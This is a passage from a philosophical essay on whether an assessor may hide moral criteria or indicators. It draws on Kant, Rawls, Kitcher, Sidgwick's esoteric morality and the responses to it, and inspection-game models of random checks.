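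Rex's other failures do put limits on the draw. Replacing the whole list every year would make it hard for managers to plan, which counts against Manheim's advice to use a secret metric once and then discard it. The assessor has to follow the announced rule. An office with enough staff to do well on only 12 indicators could reasonably object to a draw from 20, because the draw works by making managers attend to all 20.

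Celano argues that publicity also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the rule, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a state mailed the laws to each citizen in a sealed envelope, everyone would know the law, but nobody would know whether anyone else did. Celano thinks many people would deny that these laws were public. Similarly, if an assessor sent the criteria separately to managers and tenants, a tenant could quote a criterion to a manager without being sure that the manager had seen it.

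### Kant's test and the police raid

Immanuel Kant asked whether a principle would still work if everybody knew about it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that actions affecting other people's rights "are wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small one because the small one divides its territory. If the large state announced this principle, other small states would unite against it. The large state therefore has to hide the principle, and Kant took this as a sign that the principle is wrong.

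The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the test is limited. The test applies to the maxim rather than to each action, and it doesn't require anyone to publish anything. It can show that a maxim is wrong, but not that it is right. Kant noted that people with decidedly superior power don't need to conceal their plans. So an assessor who could safely ignore the tenants might publish terrible criteria and lose nothing.

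The test's result also depends on how much detail the maxim contains. The encyclopedia's example is a police raid on a local mafia. If the police announced the date, the mafiosi would hide, so a maxim that includes the date fails the test. It doesn't follow that the raid is unjust. A more general maxim, to raid criminals without warning when there is good evidence against them, could be public without spoiling the raid.

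Whether a secret draw passes Kant's publicity test also depends on how general its maxim is, and Kant didn't say how general a maxim should be. "Judge the office on these four indicators and tell nobody" fails, because publishing it would defeat its purpose. "Draw four of the 20 published indicators after the year ends" passes easily. It works better when managers know about it, because they can respond only to a risk they have heard of. But "use whatever test will improve the office most" also passes easily, and an assessor could cite it to justify hiding almost anything.

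The philosopher David Luban has suggested revising the test so that if publicity would defeat a plan, this counts against the plan only when the reason is at least partly morally justifiable. If managers learned this year's four indicators in advance, the draw would stop working because they would neglect the other 16, which is not a morally justifiable reason. But if the assessor has been secretly counting tenants' silence as satisfaction, publishing that would cause trouble because tenants would rightly object. Luban's version counts more heavily against secrets that protect an assessor from justified objections than against secrets that prevent people from exploiting the assessment. The same secret can do both, though, and an assessor may sincerely believe that it only prevents exploitation.

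When answering freedom-of-information requests, American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because either answer would reveal what they are protecting. According to the encyclopedia, a principle that allows this can pass Kant's test if the public can discuss the legitimate grounds for refusal and there are procedural checks. As a similar safeguard, an assessor could publish the reasons for hiding a draw and let someone independent check that they were the real ones.

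### Standards that people can check together

The political philosopher John Rawls wanted principles of justice to be a standard that citizens could use together when they examined their institutions. Hooker, in *Publicity in morality*, notes that Rawls traced the idea back through Kurt Baier to Kant. Rawls's publicity condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, has three parts:

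- The principles must not depend for their success on some people's ignorance of them.
- They must tell people clearly enough what to do, using information that people can actually get.
- Others must be able to verify whether people are complying, at least on the whole. Anyone can see how much litter there is in a park without knowing who dropped it.

The first part rules out secret criteria, including the arrangement Bernard Williams attacked as "Government House utilitarianism", in which an elite keeps the real standard to itself. The third part requires public results, since nobody can verify compliance from a verdict they can't see. It would be enough for all three parts if the assessor published the four indicators and the data afterwards, without advance notice of the draw.

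Rawls's condition also affects which criteria an assessor can use. He thought nobody could measure welfare accurately enough for it to serve as a public standard, which is one reason his principles distribute things like rights, opportunities and income instead. But criteria that are easy to verify tend to be easy to count, which makes them especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law. An assessor who takes Rawls's advice may therefore end up with a verifiable test that many people can game.

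G. A. Cohen thought that the demands for clarity and verification were too strict. One of his examples was the principle that women shouldn't have to do more housework than men for no good reason. If a husband says his back hurts too much for him to wash up, nobody can measure the pain exactly and weigh it against everything else he and his wife have done. Few people would abandon the principle because of that. His other example was wartime Britain, where everyone was supposed to do their bit although nobody could have said precisely how much that was. Cohen thought it was enough for people to make an effort in good faith.

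One reply, set out in the encyclopedia, is that clarity matters more when a principle asks more of people. Someone who makes large sacrifices needs to know when they have done enough and whether others are doing their share. On these grounds, a manager who might lose their job over an assessment has a strong claim to clear standards. In any case, Cohen's examples support vague criteria, not secret ones. People in wartime Britain may not have known how much to do, but they knew they were supposed to do something.

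### Votes for women and the wrong denominator

Suppose that in 1870 somebody in the United States set out to measure progress in political inclusion by the share of adult men who had the right to vote. This wouldn't have seemed strange at a time when people could campaign for "manhood suffrage" as a democratic ideal. In a town of 1,000 men and 1,000 women where every man could vote and no woman could, the indicator would stand at 100 percent. It would still stand at 100 percent after women won the vote, even though the electorate had doubled. If the assessor counted all adults instead, the figure would rise from 50 to 100 percent.

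Both cases use political inclusion as the criterion. The prejudice is in the denominator, and an assessor who shared it would have no reason to look there. The women of the town would probably notice it quickly if they could see how the assessor calculated the figure. If they saw only the criterion and the score, they might suspect that something was wrong but be unable to say what.

Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, a review of Kitcher's book, recounts some of the history of women's suffrage in the United States. In 1872 Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis and was refused. She took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine male justices declined to read the Fourteenth Amendment as giving women the vote. Some men argued that women were too delicate for politics. In an 1897 speech in Chicago, the reformer Jane Addams declined to claim that women were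 better than men. Women hadn't wrecked railroads or corrupted legislatures, she said, but then "we have not had the chance". During the First World War women joined the workforce in large numbers, which made it harder to call them fragile. In August 1920 Tennessee became the last state needed to ratify the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote. The people whom the old standard left out had changed what counted as progress, and hardly anyone today would say that a country where only men can vote has achieved universal suffrage.

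Openness helped because Minor knew what she was challenging. If the official had turned her away under secret criteria, she could only have guessed whether the reason was her sex or something else. But the exclusion of women was public throughout the 48 years between her attempt and the amendment, so publicity was clearly not enough. One of the commentators in Kitcher's book argues that much moral progress has come from oppressed people seizing power rather than from conversation. Kellogg finds both power and conversation incomplete as explanations, because neither explains how opponents came to change preferences that had seemed fixed, and puts more weight on changes in social habits. On any of these accounts, publishing a prejudiced standard gives its victims something definite to challenge, but overturning it may still take them decades.

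The public can also be more prejudiced than the assessor. In 1872 a published indicator that counted women might have caused an outcry, and an enlightened assessor might have preferred to use it quietly. Luban answers that we need some reason to think the people in charge know better. Wise people may be few, but that doesn't mean the few who lead are wise. The nine justices knew far more law than most people, and they still didn't see what Minor saw.

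A related argument is that public criteria make it safer to trust assessors. Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, discusses Allen Buchanan's view that excessive deference to moral authorities is dangerous both for those who defer and for those they might wrong. Buchanan thinks people must rely on others for most of what they know, so he wants institutions that make this reliance safer. If a criterion is published, people can trust an assessor most of the time and check when something looks wrong, which they can't do if it is permanently hidden.

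To let others correct errors, an assessor has to publish the indicators, weights, data and results as well as the criteria. The mistake in the suffrage example was in an indicator, and another assessor might list women's votes but give them a weight of zero. A tenant might accept the share of complaints that end in a remedy as a measure, but know that the office recorded her own complaint as remedied when nobody had fixed anything. She can point this out only if she sees how the assessor used the figures.

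This still allows a secret draw, as long as the assessor discloses its result afterwards. Women could have objected to the denominator without knowing whether the indicator would be drawn that year. If an indicator itself stayed secret for one assessment, people could eventually criticize it, but too late to help anyone that assessment had already harmed. The delay is easier to justify when the assessor can reverse the verdict than when an office has already closed or a tenant has lost a home.

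Error correction also doesn't require the assessor to choose the criteria in public. James Madison thought that if members of the 1787 Constitutional Convention had publicly committed to positions at the start, they would have felt obliged to keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites work by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, who found that central bank advisers with careers to think about were less likely to voice dissent when the bank released its minutes. An assessor's staff might similarly be more willing to say in private that an indicator is biased. Jon Elster proposed combining private committees with public plenary debates to write constitutions, and something similar could work for moral criteria. The committee could speak freely, but would know that the public would examine whatever it produced.

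### Progress as a conversation

Kitcher gives openness a more fundamental role in democratic contractualism, his method for repairing a society's moral practices (Kellogg lists its 11 principles). A situation becomes a candidate for inquiry if accepted morality permits it but some people resent it, and urgent cases come first. The inquiry should approximate an ideal conversation, one that represents the perspectives of everyone with a stake in the matter and whose participants use the best available information and engage sympathetically with one another. A solution is justified if the participants in such a conversation would endorse it. A change is progressive if it would be "retained in an indefinitely proceeding sequence of justified resolutions", which means roughly that people would keep endorsing it however long such conversations went on.

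Suppose tenants complain that the housing office closes reports of damp by sending a form letter. On Kitcher's account, the conversation about this practice would include tenants, managers and the staff who send the letters, all of whom would know how many homes were damp and what repairs cost. They might agree that nobody should close a report until an inspector has visited. Adopting that rule was moral progress if later conversations, informed by experience of it, would continue to endorse it. Kitcher rejects the idea that there is also a mind-independent moral truth the rule has to match.

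The conversation is an ideal, but Kitcher intends the method for real people. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he calls the citizens' convention on climate that Emmanuel Macron set up in France a good start.

Lane clarifies what the conversation contributes by adapting a distinction Rawls drew about justice. A perfect procedure guarantees a result that is right by some independent standard. Rawls's example was dividing a cake equally by having the person who cuts it take the last slice. An imperfect procedure, such as a criminal trial, makes the right result more likely but can fail. A pure procedure has no independent standard, so a result is right because the procedure produced it. If people gamble on fair terms, for example, whatever they end up with is fair. Lane interprets democratic contractualism as a pure procedure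 for moral progress, in which a change counts as progress solely because of the kind of conversation that led to it.

If the conversation is an imperfect procedure, an assessor with hidden criteria may miss something that the tenants would have pointed out, but may also get the right answer without them. If it is a perfect procedure, hiding the criteria from participants removes the guarantee of a right answer, though the result could still be right by luck. If it is a pure procedure, there is no independent answer for the assessor to get right. Tenants who accept a change without knowing what it is for, or what will count as evidence that it has worked, are not properly informed, so their acceptance cannot make it progress and the assessor has no progress to announce.

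One complication is that Kitcher's definition concerns what people *would* endorse. He allows individuals who face a moral problem to work out for themselves what the relevant group would say, and he wants to include the perspectives of future generations, who cannot take part. An assessor could therefore imagine the whole conversation in private and derive hidden criteria from it. If the assessor imagined it correctly, the resulting change might be progressive. But this would only be a guess, and the people best placed to correct it would not know about it. On this reading, progress is still possible when the criteria are secret, but the assessor's secret procedure cannot be what makes a change progressive.

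If the conversation has to take place, its participants need to know the criteria, indicators, weights and past results, as well as the rule for the draw. They could still agree to keep the draw itself secret until the end of the year. They would understand how people game a known test, and they would have agreed to the temporary gap in their knowledge. But managers also have a stake, and a secret draw exposes them to extra risk. If they would reject it even after hearing the tenants' case sympathetically, Kitcher's method doesn't justify it. Managers have no such veto under the arguments from fair notice and error correction.

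### When nobody complains

A method that starts with complaints has trouble when people have learned not to complain. Kitcher calls this problem false consciousness. It arises when a society's morality reserves some ways of living for one group, and members of another group accept their exclusion even though they could have benefited from living in those ways. In the extreme case, everyone accepts it. If every woman in 1870 had agreed that politics was for men, the assessor could have published the male-only denominator and received no objections.

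Indicators can make a lack of complaints look like success. Suppose 200 of the housing office's homes are damp, and the tenants believe they caused it by drying clothes indoors. One of them complains anyway, and the office repairs the wall. The office has now remedied 100 percent of complaints, although the other 199 homes are still damp.

Kitcher's solution is to require societies to review such restrictions periodically, even when nobody has challenged them. Testini (2024), in *Kitcher, Philip, Moral Progress*, says his main tool is the kind of social experiment that John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor proposed for testing Victorian prejudices about the sexes. A society can find out what women are suited to by letting them try different roles instead of arguing about it.

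Lane doubts that the pure version of Kitcher's theory can explain why anyone has to do this. A belief with a bad origin might still survive a better conversation, and the pure view has no other standard by which to call it false in advance. So it can't dismiss the women's acceptance just because it came from a culture that ignored women's opinions. Kitcher could concede that nobody is obliged to make progress where nobody complains. Or he could say that the restriction is wrong whatever people think of it, but that would rely on an independent standard, and the procedure would no longer be pure. Lane has some sympathy for the first option, since people almost always learn that something is morally wrong because someone tells them. But that option implies that a perfectly successful indoctrination leaves nothing to put right, which many others will find hard to accept.

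Other critics find independent standards elsewhere in theories of this kind. Testini argues that the ideal conversation already assumes everyone has an equal right to take part, which is a moral judgement. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, makes a similar objection to Rahel Jaeggi's definition of progress as a process of learning from experience. Opponents of immigration also say they have learned from experience. Fuerstein thinks they are badly wrong, but can explain why only by appealing to views about facts and morality that don't come from the learning process. Lane asks why solving the problems people happen to have should count as moral improvement and not just convenience, and concludes that it is still an open question whether a pure theory can succeed.

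The constitutive argument is therefore the strictest objection to hidden criteria, but it depends on the most doubtful premise. If the pure version fails, the conversation is at best a good way to find out what would be an improvement, and the main objection to hiding the criteria is that mistakes become harder to find.

An assessor who suspects false consciousness has a reason to use criteria that the people affected never asked for, but has no need to keep those criteria secret. For example, if tenants who blame their laundry for the damp in their homes read that the assessor treats damp as the landlord's responsibility, some of them may start complaining.

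## The case for keeping moral standards themselves from the public

*Esoteric morality* is the view that it can be right to keep some moral truths or standards from most people. Some standards are useful when public, such as the standard that landlords are responsible for damp, which tenants can use. Others might do harm if everyone knew them, because people would apply them badly or treat them as excuses. The view is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates proposes that ordinary people should grow up believing that they came out of the earth with gold, silver or bronze in them, while the philosophers who rule them know that this is a myth.

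The modern debate is mostly about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. Utilitarianism is the best-known version, and in its classic form the only results that matter are happiness and suffering.

### Sidgwick's exceptions

The classic argument comes from the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), he asked when a utilitarian may break a rule that generally makes people happier, such as the rule against lying. Many exceptions need no secrecy, such as lying when somebody asks how you voted in a secret ballot. Lies usually do harm by misleading people and weakening trust. But here it is useful to mislead the questioner, and if people stop trusting what others say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret. Every voter has the same reasons to lie, so a utilitarian would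 want everyone to follow a rule against lying that includes this exception.

Other exceptions work only if few people make them. Sidgwick thought it would be a terrible crime for everyone to remain celibate, but nobody minds if some people do, because most people want to marry. Telling everyone that celibacy is permissible doesn't weaken that desire, but telling everyone that lying is permissible would weaken the moral feeling that keeps lies rare. So an exception that depends on other people's moral feelings may be safe only while most of them don't know about it.

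Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be confident enough to rely on an exception like this. He expected most doubtful cases to involve exceptions for people in exceptional circumstances or for people of exceptional intellect, temperament or character. Enlightened utilitarians would accept such exceptions, but in his own society, introducing a subtler rule might weaken ordinary morality more than it improved it. He concluded that it may be right to recommend privately what it would be wrong to advocate openly, to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another, or to do secretly what it would be wrong to do in public. He thought it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend to a friend, if one can count on perfect secrecy.

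Although Sidgwick published this argument in a book, it seemed expedient to him "that the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". Most people think that secrecy can't make a bad act good, and he wanted them to go on thinking so, because disapproval can't restrain acts that nobody knows about.

Sidgwick hoped secrecy would eventually become unnecessary, because in a community of enlightened utilitarians everybody would act on the same principles and could know that the others did too. He also distrusted professions that privately relax an ordinary moral rule for their own members. He thought a utilitarian should usually either defend the relaxed rule openly or get the profession to obey the ordinary one. He thought the second was more often right, because most relaxed rules of this kind serve the members' convenience.

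### The general, the surgeon and the ten percent

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010; published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013), de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that Sidgwick was right on every point and give an example for each of his conclusions.

Suppose 1,000 people each earn £40,000 a year and could spare £20,000. A charity campaign that asks for everything they can spare persuades ten of them and raises £200,000. A campaign that asks for 10 percent of their income persuades 300 and raises £1.2 million. If the numbers are anything like this, a consequentialist should campaign for 10 percent. But campaigners who have given their own 10 percent could still do more good by giving more, so they ought to. They should also tell the truth to a friend who asks privately and would live up to the harder standard.

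In another example, a soldier facing life imprisonment for desertion begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trustworthy people know what he did, so the general gives him duties behind the front line and has the records destroyed. The army would fight less well if it learned that young fathers could desert without punishment, but since nobody will find out, mercy helps the family and harms no one. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also describe an officer who teaches a select few how to break terrorists psychologically and orders everybody else to treat prisoners humanely.

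De Lazari-Radek and Singer's most extreme case is a surgeon who could let a patient die during a delicate operation and use the organs to save four others. They accept that killing the patient would be right if perfect secrecy were certain and the surgeon would never be tempted to do it again in riskier circumstances. Because real surgeons can't know these things, De Lazari-Radek and Singer think it's probably better to tell doctors, even in private, that they should never consider killing a patient who wants to live.

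Some philosophers reply that a secret morality isn't a morality. Bernard Gert, for example, defined morality as a public system that everyone it judges can understand. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that a definition can't settle what the general should do. He can still ask whether he would accept another general doing the same in similar circumstances, as long as those include the secrecy. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) also rejects the requirement that a moral theory be fit for everyone to accept. He argues that even its most plausible version begs the question against esoteric theories and is too demanding. Most moral theories include a duty to prevent disasters, and preventing one might require some people to stop believing the theory.

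This defence of secrecy is narrower than it may sound. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think there are strong reasons for openness in most cases:

- People who share a moral code find it easier to trust one another.
- Open discussion exposes mistakes, and a secretive elite can't ask the people it manipulates what they think of its plans.
- Elites tend to feel superior and to find justifications for their own privileges.
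- Children learn morality in public, so most of it has to consist of rules that everyone knows.
- Most people don't want those in authority to deceive them, which matters in itself if satisfying people's preferences is part of what makes results good.

They agree with Sidgwick that society should publicly condemn esoteric morality, and they tell readers who dislike the idea that their reaction is healthy. This position is awkward to defend in print but consistent, because an act can be right even when praising it would do harm.

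### Government House

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind officials who teach the local population simple rules and privately excuse themselves from following them. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, excerpted in the economist Bryan Caplan's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer agrees that the colonial attitude is objectionable but denies that esoteric morality depends on it. The general who spares a deserter doesn't have to think he belongs to a superior race or class.

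That answers the charge against the theory but not the worry about institutions. De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves picture colonial administrators who discuss policy with one another and with their government, but never with the people they rule. Such administrators will tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everybody. Consequentialists can therefore accept Williams's phrase as a good warning about how secretive officials behave, but it doesn't show that a secret standard is false.

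Williams also made a deeper objection in *The point of view of the universe* (2009), an essay first published in 1982. He argued that utilitarianism separates the justification of people's moral dispositions from the dispositions themselves, though these make up much of who they are. A utilitarian may value loyalty to friends because loyal people produce more happiness, but a loyal friend doesn't think that way. Esoteric morality divides a society similarly, because some people know the justification while others have the dispositions. Williams added elsewhere that if nobody thought as a utilitarian, nothing worth calling utilitarianism would be left. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply, following Derek Parfit, that a theory can be true even if people would do better to believe another one. The reply seems logically right to me, but it won't satisfy anyone who expects a moral theory to be something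 people can live by.

The book chapter *Government House Moral Theory* (2021) draws on Williams's work to try to reconstruct an argument against officials who hide their real moral reasons, but finds none that succeeds.

Another drawback of secrecy is that once people know a speaker accepts esoteric morality, they have less reason to take the speaker's public standards at face value. For example, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan noticed that Singer, who once argued that people should give away everything they could spare, had recommended about 10 percent in a debate with him. Having read the 2010 paper, Caplan concluded that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. Singer told Walker that promoting 10 percent because it raises more money would be esoteric morality, but that he would explain this to anyone who questioned the figure. He added that he hadn't endorsed it for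 years, and that his current scale rises to a third of income for high earners. Even so, an assessor known to accept esoteric morality could publish sincere criteria and still not convince the tenants.

Walker could think only of noble lies that had failed, such as American officials' early advice that masks didn't work against Covid, which may have been meant to save supplies for medical staff. Singer couldn't immediately name one that had worked. This is weak evidence against secrecy, since successful lies tend to stay hidden, but it also leaves defenders of noble lies with little evidence.

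### Hooker on blame

Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, thinks an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted them. In *Ideal Code, Real World*, he rejected Sidgwick's proposal as paternalistic duplicity, which he thought would be wrong even if it did the most good. On its own, this objection is only a conviction that Sidgwick's defenders don't share.

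De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue that Hooker can't avoid secrecy himself, because his code lets people break rules to prevent disasters. They imagine an army in which one soldier, a genius, correctly sees that resistance is hopeless and escapes. The others can follow only the simplest rules, such as staying at their posts until ordered to retreat. A television crew asks the genius why he left. If he explains that the rule has exceptions, other soldiers will start to see disasters everywhere and desert, and the country will fall. So he has to lie about his reasons, even under Hooker's rules. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that Hooker can't rule out secrecy in every case.

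Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, concedes that a single code for everyone is less compelling when people differ greatly in intelligence, and says that rule-utilitarians have been concerned with people who are roughly alike. His better argument is that, on De Lazari-Radek and Singer's view, people can act wrongly without deserving blame, and it can be right to blame them for acting rightly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that people should usually make decisions by good public rules, and they find it hard to see what good could come of blaming someone who does. They also think that someone who rightly breaks a public rule in secret should sometimes face public hostility if the secret gets out, since otherwise people will think the rule no longer holds.

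Hooker finds this very hard to believe. We ordinarily think that blame depends on what a person did, not on whether blaming them would be useful. If public rules settle which acts deserve blame, he argues, they probably also settle which acts are wrong. This argument relies on a close link between wrongness and blame that act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, deliberately reject. It shows that their view conflicts sharply with ordinary thinking about blame, but it doesn't prove the view false.

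### Who knows how heavy a burden is

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2020 that critics of esoteric morality had mostly failed to explain what was wrong with it. He thought its defenders could answer the charges that it is incoherent, deceptive, unfair or useless as a guide to action. For instance, a consequentialist can answer the charge of unfairness by declining to blame people who are judged by a standard they don't know.

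Cholbi's own objection is about evidence. Any moral theory implies that some people should bear burdens so that others can benefit. To know whether that is justified, we need to know how heavy the burdens are, and the best initial evidence comes from the people who bear them. An assessor who has never lived in a damp flat may think that a six-month wait for repairs is only a nuisance, while a tenant with an asthmatic child has seen how the damp affects the child. The tenant could be mistaken or self-serving, but the assessor needs a reason to discount what she says.

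This doesn't yet rule out secrecy, because the assessor could ask about damp without revealing any criteria. Cholbi replies that a theory has to be judged as a whole. If tenants find their burdens unacceptable, the fault could lie in how the theory counts welfare, how it compares people or how much it demands. An assessor who admits that the tenants' views on burdens matter has little excuse for ignoring their views on the rest of the theory. Cholbi concludes that a theory has to be open to everyone it applies to before anyone can fully justify it.

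The first half of this argument is strong, but the second is less secure because, as Cholbi accepts, tenants have no special knowledge of the theory's other parts. A defender of secrecy could agree that tenants' opinions would be useful evidence but think that the harm of disclosure would outweigh their value. The argument also concerns what people can justify, and a theory that nobody has justified may still be true. But an assessor who assigns weights to different people's burdens needs justified weights, so Cholbi's objection matters more here than it does to a philosopher asking which theory is true.

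Cholbi also separates esoteric theories from indirect ones. Under an indirect theory, people usually follow simple rules instead of calculating results, but everyone can know the reasons for the rules. Singer's version of the 10 percent standard, which includes an honest explanation for anyone who asks, is close to an indirect theory. Some of the appeal of esoteric morality probably comes from cases where a simple public rule would be enough.

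### Scoring other people by a secret standard

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's examples of the general, the surgeon and the charity donor all concern what people should do themselves, so they do not cover an assessor who scores others by an undisclosed standard.

Suppose the housing office's assessor privately believes that staff should make whichever repair does the most good, even if other tenants have waited longer. The assessor fears that staff who heard this would help their friends first and justify it by citing need. The published criterion is therefore that staff should make repairs in the order tenants report them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument could justify this choice if the fear is well founded.

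Suppose a manager keeps strictly to the queue. She deserves 100 points by the published criterion but only 60 by the private one, because several urgent repairs waited behind trivial ones. If the assessor gives her 60 and she loses her bonus, she has lost it for doing as she was told. She can't learn from the score, because the assessor can't explain it without revealing the private criterion. She may even conclude that she should have followed the queue more strictly. A consequentialist has no reason to give her the low score, since it harms her without helping the tenants.

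De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss a similar problem, in which a man has learned never to lie because his teachers didn't trust him to recognise the exceptions. He refuses to lie even to save an innocent person's life. They suggest that a consequentialist apparently has to judge him by the rules he was given, and so hold different people to different standards. Alternatively, everyone could be held to the same standard of doing what seems best to them in their circumstances. He meets the standard on either approach. Praise and punishment are acts with their own consequences, so they need a separate justification.

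The defence of esoteric morality therefore gives an assessor some reason to choose public criteria by a private standard, but hardly any reason to score people by that standard. The assessor could still privately measure how much good the queue does and use the findings to improve next year's published rule, without penalising anyone. But announcing that the office had made moral progress when only the private measure had risen would mislead tenants, who would take the announcement to be about the published criteria.

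Regular assessment also makes this kind of secrecy hard to maintain. Sidgwick's exceptions had to be rare, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that the more often a surgeon killed patients for their organs, the more likely people would be to find out. When an assessor scores hundreds of offices every year, the offices' managers have hundreds of chances to compare results and work out the standard.

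### Misuse and gaming

The assessor in this example hid a standard because staff would misuse it. People misuse a standard when knowing it leads them to act worse, as when staff take "need" as permission to favour their friends. Hiding an indicator serves a different purpose, which is to stop staff from gaming it, for example by closing complaints with form letters.

Climate change may offer a real example of a standard that people would misuse. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss the problem that if one person's contribution to climate change makes no difference, consequentialism gives no reason to judge that contribution negatively. Someone might accept this and still not want everybody to hear it, since millions of people could take it as an excuse. The worry is that people would act on the standard because they believed it, not that they would try to fool a measure.

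Explaining a standard better can reduce misuse, and Sidgwick thought secrecy would become unnecessary if everyone understood and accepted utilitarianism. But explanation does much less to prevent gaming. A manager may understand exactly what a proper remedy is and still send a form letter to earn a bonus.

An assessor who hides a standard for fear of misuse also has to claim better moral judgement than the people who would misuse it, which is the assumption that reminded Williams of Government House. Hiding an indicator only requires the assessor to think that managers respond to incentives, as assessors do too. Managers can have entirely correct beliefs about how to treat tenants without knowing which indicators will count. If they don't know the real criterion, their beliefs may be false, and the assessor may need them to stay false for as long as the danger of misuse lasts. The danger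 of gaming a particular assessment, by contrast, ends when that assessment is over.

But an assessor can use a hidden indicator to apply a hidden criterion. Suppose the assessor publishes the rule about the queue but secretly counts how many urgent repairs staff made out of turn, and says the secrecy is meant to prevent gaming. A manager who sincerely followed the published criterion would do badly on this indicator, because it measures something else. An assessor who is only worried about gaming should be able to show after the assessment that every hidden indicator was evidence for a criterion managers already knew.

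## The case for publishing the rules and hiding only the draw

To counter gaming, Bevan and Hood proposed making targets "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". In the housing office example, the assessor would publish the criteria, the 20 indicators and the rule for the draw before the year begins, but reveal the four drawn indicators only after it ends.

The remedy follows public finance scholar David Heald's distinction between event transparency and process transparency. Event transparency is, roughly, openness about particular facts, such as which four indicators will count this year. Under process transparency, people are assured that officials followed an established procedure, and officials publish the documents afterwards. Bevan and Hood's lottery has complete process transparency, even though nobody can predict the numbers. Bevan and Hood conclude that random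 monitoring conflicts only with "a very extended version of the transparency principle", and they doubt that this version suits performance monitoring.

Bevan and Hood don't want uncertainty everywhere. If a target is a general standard, such as treating tenants with respect, managers gain little from knowing when the assessor will come. Advance knowledge helps them more when the target is more precise. The most extreme example is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. The official inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths at doctors' practices, a method that would have identified him in 1988 from historical data. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known how many deaths would trigger an investigation, he would probably have stayed below that number.

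This case qualifies the argument that fairness requires an assessor to publish thresholds. Ambulance trusts have to meet the eight-minute limit, but no doctor has a duty to keep deaths below a certain number. Investigators use that number only to decide where to look. An assessor can therefore fairly hide a threshold that triggers an investigation, but not one that decides the verdict.

### A published chance of being checked

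Managers who know the odds of a draw may be able to work out how much they can safely neglect. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that began with arms control in the 1960s, show when they can. These games model an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who has promised to follow a rule but might gain by breaking it. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field, whose applications also include accounting and environmental surveillance.

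*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and each check costs the company €1.20. The company decides whether to check a passenger and the passenger decides whether to pay, and neither knows the other's choice.

| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | Company gets €1.80, passenger loses €3 | Company gets €58.80, passenger loses €60 |
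| Company doesn't check | Company gets €3, passenger loses €3 | Both get nothing |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If everyone pays, the company saves money by not checking. If it never checks, nobody pays. If nobody pays, it profits by checking everyone, and then everyone pays again. So each side has to be unpredictable, and the game settles where neither can gain by changing its behaviour.

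For passengers, this happens when dodging costs as much on average as paying. If the company checks a share p of passengers, dodging costs €60p on average, which equals the €3 fare when p is 5 percent. For the company, a check costs €1.20 and brings in €60 if the passenger is a dodger, so checks break even when 2 percent of passengers dodge. In equilibrium, the company therefore checks 5 percent of passengers, and 2 percent dodge.

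The 5 percent figure doesn't have to be secret. A passenger who reads it on a poster learns only that dodging costs as much on average as a ticket. But the passenger mustn't know whether there is an inspector on this train. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost, although the frequency of checks was close to what the model recommends. Avenhaus suggests that the fines fell short partly because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked.

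Publishing the odds can even be an advantage. In the example, 2 percent of passengers dodge because the company would stop checking if everyone paid. Suppose it instead announces that it will check 6 percent of passengers whatever happens, and everyone believes it. Dodging then costs €3.60 on average, so every passenger who cares only about money pays. Maschler (1966) introduced the idea in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. He pointed out that the inspector can announce a random strategy in advance, whereas someone who has promised to obey can't openly threaten to break the promise. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that in a much wider class of games, a player who can commit to a strategy first does at least as well as when both sides choose at once.

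The transport company gains almost nothing from its announcement. It makes about €2.94 per passenger either way, because fines from dodgers make up for lost fares. An assessor's position is different because fining the housing office doesn't give any tenant a remedy. Von Stengel (2014) shows in *Recursive Inspection Games* that an inspector who would rather see the rule obeyed than catch someone breaking it does strictly better by committing.

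But the commitment to inspect has to be credible. After several good years, a ministry might decide that inspections waste money and quietly stop them, and managers who expected this would start neglecting things before it happened. Von Stengel imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel or similar device with odds that others can verify.

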